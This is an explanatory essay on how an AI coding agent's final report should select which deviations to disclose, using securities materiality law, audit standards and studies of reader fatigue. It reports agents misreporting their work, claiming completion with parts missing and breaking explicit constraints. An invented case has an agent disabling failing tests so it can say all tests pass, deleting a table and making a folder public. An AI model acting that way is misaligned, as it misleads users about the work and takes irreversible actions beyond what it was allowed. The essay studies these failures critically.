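# Which deviations an AI agent should report, and how much its readers can take in

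## What an agent's report contains and why it must leave things out

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. It opens files, edits them, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, until it judges the task finished. The person who set the task is the user. A run is all the work from the user's instruction to the agent's closing message. That message is the report, which tells the user what the agent did.

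While working on a task, an agent makes many choices that nobody asked it to make. Most are trivial but a few are not, and the report has room for only some of them. Which ones to include is an open problem. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and maintain software, because developers have published thousands of sessions with these agents.

### The report and the trace

An agent's report is much shorter than the trace, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of things afterwards. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

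Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the software around an agent records each tool call in the trace as it happens, whereas the agent writes the report itself. A user who reads only the report therefore has only the agent's own account of what it did.

Users often have little besides the report to go on, because runs are long. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Those sessions were interactive, and unattended runs last longer. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes runs that last hours and some that last days. It advises developers to remind the model that, after a long stretch of unwatched work, the final message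 is the user's "first look at any of it". OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, contains nearly the same instruction and explains that the interface collapses the agent's earlier progress updates once the final answer appears.

A report may also have readers other than the user. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers often accept an agent's work after reading only the report, and that an agent which resumes the job later may have no other source on what happened before. That agent may then not know about anything the report left out.

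### Four claims for 59 actions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions and found that a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. When the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct what kinds of action the agent had taken, and how many of each, its reconstruction scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

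The 9.4% figure measures how much reports compress the work, but it isn't evidence that they hide anything important. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions cannot score above 7%. A sentence like "renamed all thirty date columns" would count as one action out of thirty. Many actions in a log are also file reads and searches that no user wants to hear about.

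The amount that reports leave out also varies very little. Reports from sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code left out only about 1.6 percentage points more than other reports. Thin reports are normal, so a user cannot take one as a sign that something went wrong.

A more worrying result in the same study is that the further a run strayed from the agent's stated plan, the more the sequence of steps in the report looked like the plan instead of the work (a correlation of 0.55). When a run stuck to the plan, the report followed the log. Agents often state a plan before they start, and on average they dropped about 28% of its steps. The measure is coarse because it sorts everything into six types of action and relies on only a handful of claims per report. It also compares the work with the agent's own plan, not with what the user asked for. Still, the result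 suggests that reports are weakest on departures from the plan, which is where a user needs them most.

### Changed, skipped, assumed

A deviation is anything the agent changed, skipped or assumed that the user did not ask for or would not expect.

An agent can change more than it was asked to. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked for a minimal database change, to let one column hold empty values, and expanded it into a full migration workflow.

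An agent can skip part of the job. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted dropdown menus for choosing a domain. The agent updated one form and said all the changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still had plain text boxes. It isn't clear whether the agent had noticed the omission, and an agent can only report omissions it knows about.

An agent can also deviate by making an assumption, which here means filling a gap in the instruction with its own guess. In one session that Tang and colleagues studied, a developer asked for pagination (numbered pages or something similar), and the agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls.

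Such gaps are common because people usually decide what they want and leave the details to the agent. Anthropic's study of Claude Code used a classifier to attribute each meaningful decision in a session to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When the agent also did most of the planning, it took about 16 actions per message, compared with about eight when the user kept control of the execution, so the users who delegate most also have the most choices to catch up on.

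The companies expect agents to fill gaps in their instructions and, up to a point, want them to. An agent that never deviated would stop at the first ambiguous instruction. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. OpenAI's developer guide recommends prompting the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and to state them.

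Agents sometimes break explicit constraints rather than just filling gaps in a request. Tang and colleagues collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something an agent had done. In 38% of them, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. In 27%, it had misread what the developer wanted, and in nearly half of those misreadings the developer had left something important out of the request. About 90% of the episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did not damage the system. However, the data include only deviations that a developer noticed and objected to, so they leave out any harm done by deviations that nobody spotted.

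### Asking, telling and recording

An agent that has deviated, or is about to, can respond in three ways that discussions of transparency often conflate.

When an agent asks, it stops before acting and lets the user decide. This gives the user the most control, but if the user is asleep, the work waits until morning. Both companies therefore recommend asking rarely. Anthropic's suggested instruction limits questions to destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, and input that only the user can provide. OpenAI's list is much the same, though OpenAI also offers a tool that lets the agent send a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer.

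In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that browse the web and found that participants responded well to clarifying questions in the middle of a task. Asking everything at the start would not help, because many assumptions arise at points that no one can predict during planning. But the researchers expect that asking about every decision, such as whether to trust a given website, would overburden people. They call for thresholds that determine when to interrupt, and for ways to make users aware of the assumptions that fall below them.

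Telling the user about a deviation means going ahead with it and disclosing it afterwards in the report. This takes some of the user's reading time but doesn't stall the run, so it makes sense to tell the user about many things that would not justify a question. The threshold for a report is the level of importance above which the agent mentions a deviation. Because the user learns of the choice only after the agent has made it, they can accept it, correct it or limit the damage, but they can't prevent it.

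Recording a deviation means storing the information without drawing the user's attention to it, so even a perfect record helps only a user who has a reason to open it. The trace automatically records actions, such as the commands the agent ran, but it captures other kinds of deviation less well. A skipped step leaves no entry, and an assumption may appear only as a line of code that looks like any other.

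### A database moved over a weekend

A made-up case shows how these distinctions work in practice. On Friday evening the owner of an online shop tells an agent to move the shop's order database to a new version over the weekend and to keep all tests passing. (Tests are small programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should.) By Monday morning the agent has finished, and it has made 40 deviations. Five of them are these:

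- (A) It deleted the old order table after copying the contents.
- (B) It made a storage folder public to get an upload through.
- (C) It switched off three failing tests.
- (D) It assumed that all timestamps were in UTC, the international reference time.
- (E) It changed the rule for rounding half-cents.

The other 35 are names, formatting and minor library versions.

Deleting the table (A) is irreversible, meaning the owner has no acceptable way to undo it. If the copy has a flaw, there may be no original left to check it against. Under either company's guidance, the agent should have asked first. Reporting the deletion afterwards is second best, but it still helps because the owner can look for a backup before someone overwrites it. The public folder (B) is easy to close again, but strangers may be able to read its contents until then.

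The disabled tests (C) are a skip. With them disabled, the agent can write that the migration is complete and all tests pass, which is true of every test that still runs. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they examined, so inaccuracy is a common problem. Omission is a separate problem, because a report can be defensible in every sentence and still give the owner no hint that three checks are gone.

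The time zone (D) and the rounding rule (E) can affect the accounts, though they look like technicalities. Suppose the shop is in Berlin and the old system stored local time. If the new system reads those times as UTC, an order placed at 23:30 on the last day of February shows up as 00:30 on the first of March, in the wrong month's accounts. One common rounding rule turns €10.125 into €10.13, and another turns it into €10.12. The difference is negligible on one order, but over thousands of orders the totals may stop matching the invoices.

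### Left out, or left unread

One way the agent's report to the shop owner can fail is through a missed disclosure, which means leaving out a material deviation. A deviation is material, roughly, if it could change what the user decides or does next, and a formal test can make this definition more precise. If the report says only that the migration succeeded, the owner opens the shop for business without knowing that the folder is still public.

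The report can also include the public folder as item 23 of 40, between a renamed column and a library update, where the owner never reads it. The agent has disclosed the deviation, but the folder stays public. This failure comes from reader fatigue, the fall in attention to each item as items grow in number or repeat. There is evidence that people leave much of what agents show them unread. Adding items makes a missed disclosure less likely but gives the reader more to read, and cutting items does the reverse.

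The problem has three main answers. An exhaustive report lists every deviation the agent knows about, which in the shop's case could mean all 40. A report that flags only grave changes mentions deviations that are irreversible, affect security or break a stated requirement. A tiered report sorts deviations by importance, which determines where, when and how prominently the user sees each one.

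## When a deviation is important enough to report

Securities lawyers and auditors have worked on a similar problem for decades. A company knows far more about itself than its shareholders do, it writes its own reports, and nobody could read a report that contained everything. Lawyers and auditors call a fact "material" if it is important enough that the company must report it. Much of the reasoning behind the term also applies to an agent's report.

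### What a reasonable shareholder would want to know

The leading US definition comes from the Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from the founder's family and put five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board then proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a statement recommending the deal. The deal went through, and Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, arguing that the statement had left out facts about National's control over TSC and about how good the terms were.

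A lower court had sided with Northway because it held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this was too low a standard, since almost anything might matter, and managers who fear a lawsuit over every omission may "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Northway didn't have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote, only that it was substantially likely to have mattered to a reasonable shareholder's decision.

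The Court also judged each omission against the "total mix" of information that shareholders already had. TSC's statement omitted the fact that National's president chaired TSC's board. But it prominently disclosed the 34% stake and the five directors, so the Court declined to rule that the missing detail was obviously material. The Court added that the statement would have been indisputably misleading if it had also left out the stake and the directors. The value of an item in an agent's report likewise depends on what else the report contains. Once the shop's agent has written that it switched off three failing tests, the names of the tests add little.

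In doubtful cases the Court favored the shareholders, partly because management controls what goes into the statement. An agent also controls what goes into its report, which is a reason to report deviations in close cases.

### Events that may never happen

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with facts whose importance depends on what happens later. For two years, Basic, a supplier to the steel industry, had been in contact with Combustion Engineering about a merger. During that time it publicly denied that it was negotiating or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. Combustion then offered $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold between the denials and the offer sued.

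Basic wanted a clear rule under which merger talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court refused, reasoning that any rule that makes a single fact decisive will cover too much or too little. It used a test from a 1968 appeals court decision that balances the probability of an event against its magnitude. A takeover ends a small company's independent existence, so talks about one can be material even when they are likely to fail.

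The Court also rejected the argument that shareholders are better off not hearing about talks that may collapse. The materiality requirement exists to filter out useless information, and it doesn't allow a company to withhold facts because readers might misunderstand them. An agent would make the same mistake if it left out the time-zone assumption (D) because the shop owner isn't a programmer. It can explain how the assumption affects the monthly accounts.

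### How auditors treat small errors

Auditors have tried to define materiality numerically. One common rule of thumb is that an error of less than 5% in an item such as net income isn't material. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), written by staff at the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accepts the 5% rule as a first step but not as a substitute for a full analysis. A small error can be material because of its nature. The bulletin's examples include errors that turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, affect compliance with a loan agreement, or increase managers' pay.

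For a coding agent, the equivalent of the 5% rule would be a count of the lines or files it changed, which would fail for the same reason. Reformatting a folder can change thousands of lines without affecting how the code behaves, while the new rounding rule (E) may take a single word. If the shop has 400 tests, the three disabled ones (C) are less than 1%, but disabling them hides an unmet requirement, much like hiding a missed forecast.

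Auditors also keep track of errors that are too small to matter individually. *ISA (UK) 450* (2016), the UK Financial Reporting Council's version of an international auditing standard, requires them to accumulate every misstatement they identify unless it is "clearly trivial". The FRC's earlier edition, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 450 Evaluation of misstatements identified during the audits*, explains that clearly trivial errors are not just "not material" but of a wholly smaller order of magnitude, so small that even their total clearly would not matter.

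Suppose an auditor sets materiality at €100,000 under a companion standard, ISA 320. An €80,000 error isn't material by size alone, but the auditor still adds it to the list because a second error of that size would take the total past €100,000. The auditor can ignore a €50 error.

The list can also change how the audit proceeds. *ISA (NZ) 450*, the XRB's New Zealand version of the standard, requires auditors to consider revising their plan if the total approaches materiality or if the errors they have found suggest there are more. An agent that has guessed wrong twice about how a database stores dates has a similar reason to check the remaining date columns before writing its report.

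SEC staff added that auditors should judge each error separately before judging the total, and that one error can't cancel another. If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading. The shop's time-zone assumption could have this effect. If the new system shifts every order an hour later, February loses the last hour of February 28 but gains the last hour of January 31. February's total may look about right, even though the orders from both hours are in the wrong month.

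The SEC staff also pointed out that US companies must keep their books accurate "in reasonable detail" even where an error would be immaterial to investors, so materiality doesn't determine what a company records. For an agent, this suggests keeping a list of deviations during the run, separate from the report, rather than relying on the trace alone.

### Would the user do anything differently?

The natural test for an agent is whether knowing about a deviation would change what the user does next. Anthropic's guide for Claude Fable 5 applies a version of this test when it suggests telling the model to keep its output short by dropping details that "don't change what the reader would do next", rather than by squeezing sentences into fragments. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that prompts for Fable 5 should also work well on that later model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable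 5.2* has a section on making final reports easy to follow and advises developers to review instructions they wrote for earlier models, so a developer who relies on the older wording should retest it.

How certain does the change have to be? If it is enough that an item *could* change what the user does, the test has the weakness that the Supreme Court found in "might", since nearly any deviation could change something. If the agent has to be sure, it will leave out too much. It makes more sense to use a probability:

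v = p × L

The value of reporting an item is v = p × L, where p is the chance that the user would act on it and L is the average loss they would avoid by acting. The item has no value if the user does nothing differently. It belongs in the report if v is greater than the loss from including it, which comes mainly from taking attention away from the other items.

The two quantities need some care:

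- L is an average over all the cases in which the user acts, including those where they check and find nothing wrong. It should also be net of the cost of acting.
- p assumes that the agent explains the item clearly. The owner may ignore "timestamps treated as UTC" but act on "some February orders may appear in March".
- "Next" has to reach beyond the user's next click. The time-zone problem may not surface until somebody closes the month's accounts.

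In *Basic*, the probability was the chance that the merger would happen, whereas in this formula p is the chance that the user responds. The chance that something is actually wrong can be counted in either p or L, but counting it in both would make the item look less important than it is. The owner would look for a backup of the deleted table (A) whether or not the copy is flawed, so the chance of a flaw belongs in L. With the time zone (D), an owner who knows how the old system stored times would act only if the agent had guessed wrong, so the chance of a wrong guess belongs in p.

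### The shop's deviations in numbers

The figures below are invented, but they show how the formula works.

| Deviation | What the owner might do | p | L | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deleted order table | Secure a backup | 0.9 | €1,000 | €900 |
| B: public folder | Close it | 0.95 | €2,000 | €1,900 |
| C: disabled tests | Get the faults fixed before opening | 0.6 | €600 | €360 |
| D: timestamps in UTC | Correct the time zone | 0.5 | €1,500 | €750 |
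| E: rounding rule | Restore the old rule | 0.2 | €400 | €80 |
| Each of the other 35 | Change it back | 0.01 | €20 | €0.20 |

For the deleted table, I assumed a 2% chance that the copy is flawed, a loss of €100,000 if it is, and a 50% chance that a backup still exists, so L = 0.02 × €100,000 × 0.5 = €1,000. For the folder, I assumed a 5% chance that a stranger copies customer data and a loss of €40,000 if that happens, so L = 0.05 × €40,000 = €2,000.

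The public folder is more important to report than the deleted table, even though deletion sounds worse, because the owner can still do something about the folder.

The estimates can be rough and still be useful. If the estimate for the rounding rule were ten times too high, the rule would still be worth €8, or 40 times as much as a typical trivial item. In a real run, though, more items may fall close to the threshold, and the result for those items would depend heavily on guesses.

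### This user or a reasonable one

Courts judge whether information is material by whether it would matter to a reasonable investor, because a company can't know what each shareholder cares about. But an agent often knows a lot about its user. If the owner has mentioned a homemade sales spreadsheet that reads the order table by column name, a renamed column is material to them, although most people wouldn't care.

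It's riskier to use such knowledge to leave things out. If the agent doesn't report the public folder because it thinks this owner doesn't care about security, it may have misjudged the owner, and the customers whose addresses are in the folder would bear part of the loss. A sensible approach is to start with what a reasonable person in the user's position would act on, add what this user is known to care about, and remove items only when the user has asked not to hear about them. This makes the report slightly longer.

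Case law offers some precedent for considering the individual. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted modern stock markets with face-to-face deals, where courts looked at how a particular investor had relied on the information. An agent's report to its user is much closer to a face-to-face deal.

### Small deviations that matter together

Adding up the items' values is only valid if their effects are independent. If they are, the 35 trivial items in the table are worth €7 in total, which seems to justify leaving them all out.

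Suppose nine of the 35 deviations are library updates that each slow the checkout page by 0.08 seconds. The owner would ignore a delay that small, so reporting any one update is worth about zero, and so is the sum of the nine values. But together the updates slow the page by 0.72 seconds. If there is a 50% chance that the owner would act on that delay, and acting would save €1,000 in lost sales, reporting the updates as a group is worth €500, which is more than reporting the disabled tests. The agent can report the group in one line that gives the total delay.

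To find such groups, an agent has to sort its deviations by what they affect, such as checkout speed or the monthly accounts. Sorting them by file or by type of change could easily miss the connection. Some groups span several runs. SEC staff warned that immaterial errors that recur for years can add up to a material one. An agent that makes the same small assumption every weekend creates the same problem, so it needs to keep its list of deviations from one run to the next.

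### Items that change only the user's trust

Almost any owner would want to know about both of these deviations, even though the formula seems to give them no value. In the first, during the migration the agent opened a file of staff salaries that it had no need to read, and did nothing with the contents. The owner has nothing to repair, so on a narrow reading the item has no value. In the second, the order table is gone and no backup exists. The owner can't recover it, so L appears to be zero.

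The narrow reading leaves out some of the owner's decisions, such as how closely to check the rest of the work and how much access to give the agent next time. After losing the table, the owner may also have to inform customers or the tax office. Once L includes losses that the owner could avoid in these ways, both items have substantial value.

The SEC staff treats intent as evidence that an error is material, because managers who deliberately shift a figure by a small amount presumably believe that investors will care about the result. If an agent switched off a test to report a clean result, the owner has reason to doubt its other claims as well.

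In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court also rejected a lower court's view that Basic's denials made the merger talks material even if they would otherwise have been insignificant. The Court reasoned that a false statement about an unimportant fact isn't enough for a claim. That makes sense in a lawsuit over particular statements, but it fits an agent's reports less well, because someone who uses the same agent every week can learn from a small falsehood how far to rely on what it reports.

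Trust could justify reporting almost anything, since even a mistyped command is some evidence about the agent. A reasonable limit is to include such an item only if it would change how much the user checks or delegates. Anthropic's Fable 5 guide suggests instructing the model to report skipped steps, with no exception for unimportant ones. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to drop details that wouldn't affect the reader's next action. One argument for the stricter rule is that users take "done" to mean that the agent completed every step they asked for.

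### Importance the agent cannot see

An agent has to estimate p and L from what it knows, and users leave out a lot. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes "unknown knowns", things a user would recognize on sight but finds too obvious to write down. The shop owner may know that the accountant's software reads the order table by column name every quarter. An agent that sees only the shop's own code will probably rate a renamed column as trivial.

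The agent can allow for some of this uncertainty. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that an outside program depends on the old column name, in which case the owner would certainly act and save €500. The value of reporting the change is then 0.9 × 0.01 × €20 + 0.1 × 1 × €500, or about €50, up from €0.20. However, an agent that reasoned this way about every item would list nearly everything.

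The agent would do better to look for evidence first. It may be able to check which other programs connect to the database, or it could keep the old names and avoid the question. If it still can't tell, it can describe the effect so that the owner can recognize a problem: "Any outside program that reads the order table by column name may stop working." That one sentence covers all the renamed columns. None of this helps with a dependency that the agent has no reason to suspect.

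### Where the comparison with companies fails

An agent usually writes for one person and can ask that person questions, whereas a company writes one document for thousands of strangers. On Friday evening the shop's agent could have asked what else uses the order data, and the answer would have settled how important several items were. The owner can ask questions too, so an omission in the agent's report is often easier to repair than one in a statement to shareholders. But the owner can't ask about a problem they don't suspect, such as a folder they don't know is public.

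Agents also have different incentives from companies. The U.S. Supreme Court worried about an avalanche of trivia because companies can face heavy damages for leaving something out. An agent faces no such penalty, and instructions to be brief encourage it to leave things out. Agents' reports are already very short, so the Court's warning applies less directly to them, though it would apply to an agent whose developers punished every omission.

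Shareholders also face a defined decision, such as how to vote on a merger, while an agent often has to guess what its user will do with the work. The disabled tests matter much more if the shop opens on Monday than if the new database is only a trial. Shareholders can also sue a company over an omission and have a court decide whether it was material. An agent usually judges its own omissions, and the user may never learn of them.

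## How closely people read what agents show them

Reporting a deviation is useful only if the user reads the report and might act on it. Most measurements of people's attention to agents come from permission prompts, short messages in which an agent names one action, usually a command it wants to run, and waits for the user to approve or reject it.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approval did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

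Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. About 17% blocked it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

About 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it, before they had seen many prompts. Reader fatigue seems to explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but not those early approvals. If reports work the same way, shortening them would recover only part of the reader's attention.

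The drop may also partly reflect differences between the testers. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester saw the command. People who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may include more who were careless from the start.

The setting could have raised or lowered the overall figure. The testers may have been less careful because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the count wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent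 replication.

The new default also makes reports more important. A user in auto mode sees few prompts, so the closing report is a larger share of what they see of the run.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

In real use, according to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. A rejection rate depends on both how many items deserve rejection and how many of those the user catches, so this gap doesn't by itself show that people read plans more carefully. For example, users who were equally attentive to both, and caught 60% of the bad items of each kind, would reject 3% of prompts if 5% were bad and 39% of plans if 65% were bad.

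The planted command avoids this problem because rejecting it was always correct, so 13.6% is a true detection rate. Anthropic doesn't give a detection rate for plans.

Plans differ from commands in other ways too. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to revise it and disrupts little before the work has started, while rejecting a command holds up work in progress. Users who ask for plans may already be more careful. Plans are also written in ordinary language, whereas a prompt often shows only a command.

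Because of that last difference, even an attentive reader can miss a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 cases of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In a report to a shop owner, the item "Timestamps treated as UTC" has the same weakness.

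People do better with fewer and plainer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging from Yan's counts, participants who decided on every action separately stopped about 60% of this overreach. That is far above 13.6%, though such frequent overreach gave them good reason to stay alert.

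Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules (allow, ask or never) for categories such as spending money or deleting things. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, yet this group stopped only about 40% of the overreach. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through when prompted, so automatic permission wasn't the main cause. The groups differed in more than the number of prompts, and people who had set rules may have felt protected by them, so the result doesn't show that extra prompts do no harm. But it is evidence against assuming that removing an item always makes people more attentive to the rest.

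Some users stop looking altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Similarly, users who find an agent's reports too long might stop opening them.

However, reports differ from prompts in ways that could make users read them more closely or less. A prompt blocks the work until the user answers, and approving is the quickest way to resume. A report needs no answer, so the user can study it at leisure or ignore it. It also comes once per run instead of dozens of times, at a point when the user probably wants to know how things went. We therefore can't use the 13.6% figure to estimate how many shop owners would notice a public folder listed as item 23 of 40.

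### People who check and still miss the fault

Even users who examine an agent's work can miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

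They then separated three things that people tend to lump together as oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they were, which the researchers measured by asking for ratings from 1 to 5.
- Behavioral oversight is what people visibly do to check the work, such as inspecting code, rereading the requirements, running tests or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

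Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, although in 65 of the 71 cases they had done at least one check beyond the required one. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5.

In one of the tasks, for example, the agent had to add up a member's approved, refunded and canceled charges. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would a test with a canceled charge, although that is a sensible test to try. A test with a €50 charge and a €50 refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero and the code would return €50.

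The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| What the participant achieved | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.)

The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people checked something but nothing specific to the task. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, people misread the evidence in front of them.

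An agent can help with this by reporting where the user should look. "I switched off three failing tests" gives the shop owner something specific to examine, while "All tests pass" encourages them to stop checking. This is an inference, since Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary what the agent told people. Reporting also wouldn't help with a defect the agent had overlooked, as it might have overlooked the refunds.

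Participants' alertness also seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result could easily change in a larger study.

The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on the tasks, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest one and 8% in the hardest. Some also felt that little was at stake. But participants had a written list of requirements to check the code against, while the shop owner has only a one-sentence instruction and would probably find a silent defect harder to spot.

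### How developers keep up with their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about their own work. Most never made a point of looking at an agent's reasoning while it worked. Afterward, they treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the output and the summary of changes for anything odd. One developer said they could "easily eyeball" the closing summary and see that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said".

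Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports resemble the plan more when the run strays from it. Checking a report against the plan is therefore risky, because the two may agree even though the work departed from both.

Not everyone in the interviews skimmed. One developer read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to review than a weekend's work. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

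In a larger survey from August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

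Developers who study the code can therefore pay little attention to the agent's actions, and some of those actions don't show up in the code. A developer could read every line of the shop's new code and not learn that the agent had made a storage folder public. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited agent actions, so many of them might learn of such a change only from the agent's report. They also have reason to doubt these reports, since 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

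These are developers' own estimates of their habits, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable. Wu and colleagues didn't measure fatigue. They only hypothesize, for later studies to test, that review gets less careful as requests pile up in a session.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also cautions that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. But some experienced users may still be watching the agent after they stop answering its prompts. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also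 interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed developers directly, though only four of them, for *I'm Not Reading All of That*, a workshop paper at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The four, all engineers at a software company in the Philippines, used an agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four concentrated while planning the task with the agent. Once it began producing code, two looked around the room, and another made the remark about the text on the screen that became the paper's title. Afterward, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained.

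The recall test is harsh, because a person can read code carefully without counting its functions. The engineer who wouldn't read all the text also noticed that the output was inconsistent and had the agent correct it. Checking the result instead of reading the text is efficient when faults show up in the result, but it would not reveal the public folder and probably would not reveal a half-cent rounding rule.

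### Repeated reminders in clinics

Some of the best data on repeated alerts come from medicine, where software has long interrupted clinicians with reminders. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analyzed 1.27 million reminders that 112 clinicians at a network of New York health centers received between January 2010 and June 2013. A typical reminder recommended a vaccination or a screening test and appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. The median clinician accepted 19% of their reminders.

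Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share. Each additional reminder went with a 30% lower chance of acceptance. This is a relative drop, so a clinician who would have accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14%. Repetition mattered separately. The researchers counted a reminder as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. With each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, acceptance fell by another 10%, for example from 20% to 18%. Repeats made up 26% of the median clinician's reminders and 32% of their drug alerts, which warn about interactions and allergies. (The paper's abstract has these two shares the wrong way round.)

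Ancker and colleagues tested whether the cause was overload, in which people have too many items to sort through and too many are useless, or desensitization, in which people respond less to a message because they have seen it before. If it were desensitization, people would respond to a new reminder at first and then respond less over time. This happened with only one of six new reminders. That one was for flu shots, and the decline probably reflected patients who had already had the shot elsewhere. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. The results fit overload better, which suggests that a report's standard warnings could stay effective as long as they usually tell the reader something new, though six reminders is a small sample.

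Clinicians may also pay attention to a reminder without accepting it. They may read it, know that the patient has refused the vaccine, and rightly dismiss it. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of later repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. Some of the apparent fatigue is probably good judgment. The study was also observational, and patients with complicated conditions may trigger more reminders while leaving less time to deal with them. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue.

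Memory is a more relevant measure for a report. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial by Baseman and colleagues, which studied public health messages sent by email, fax or text message. The odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41% for each additional message per week.

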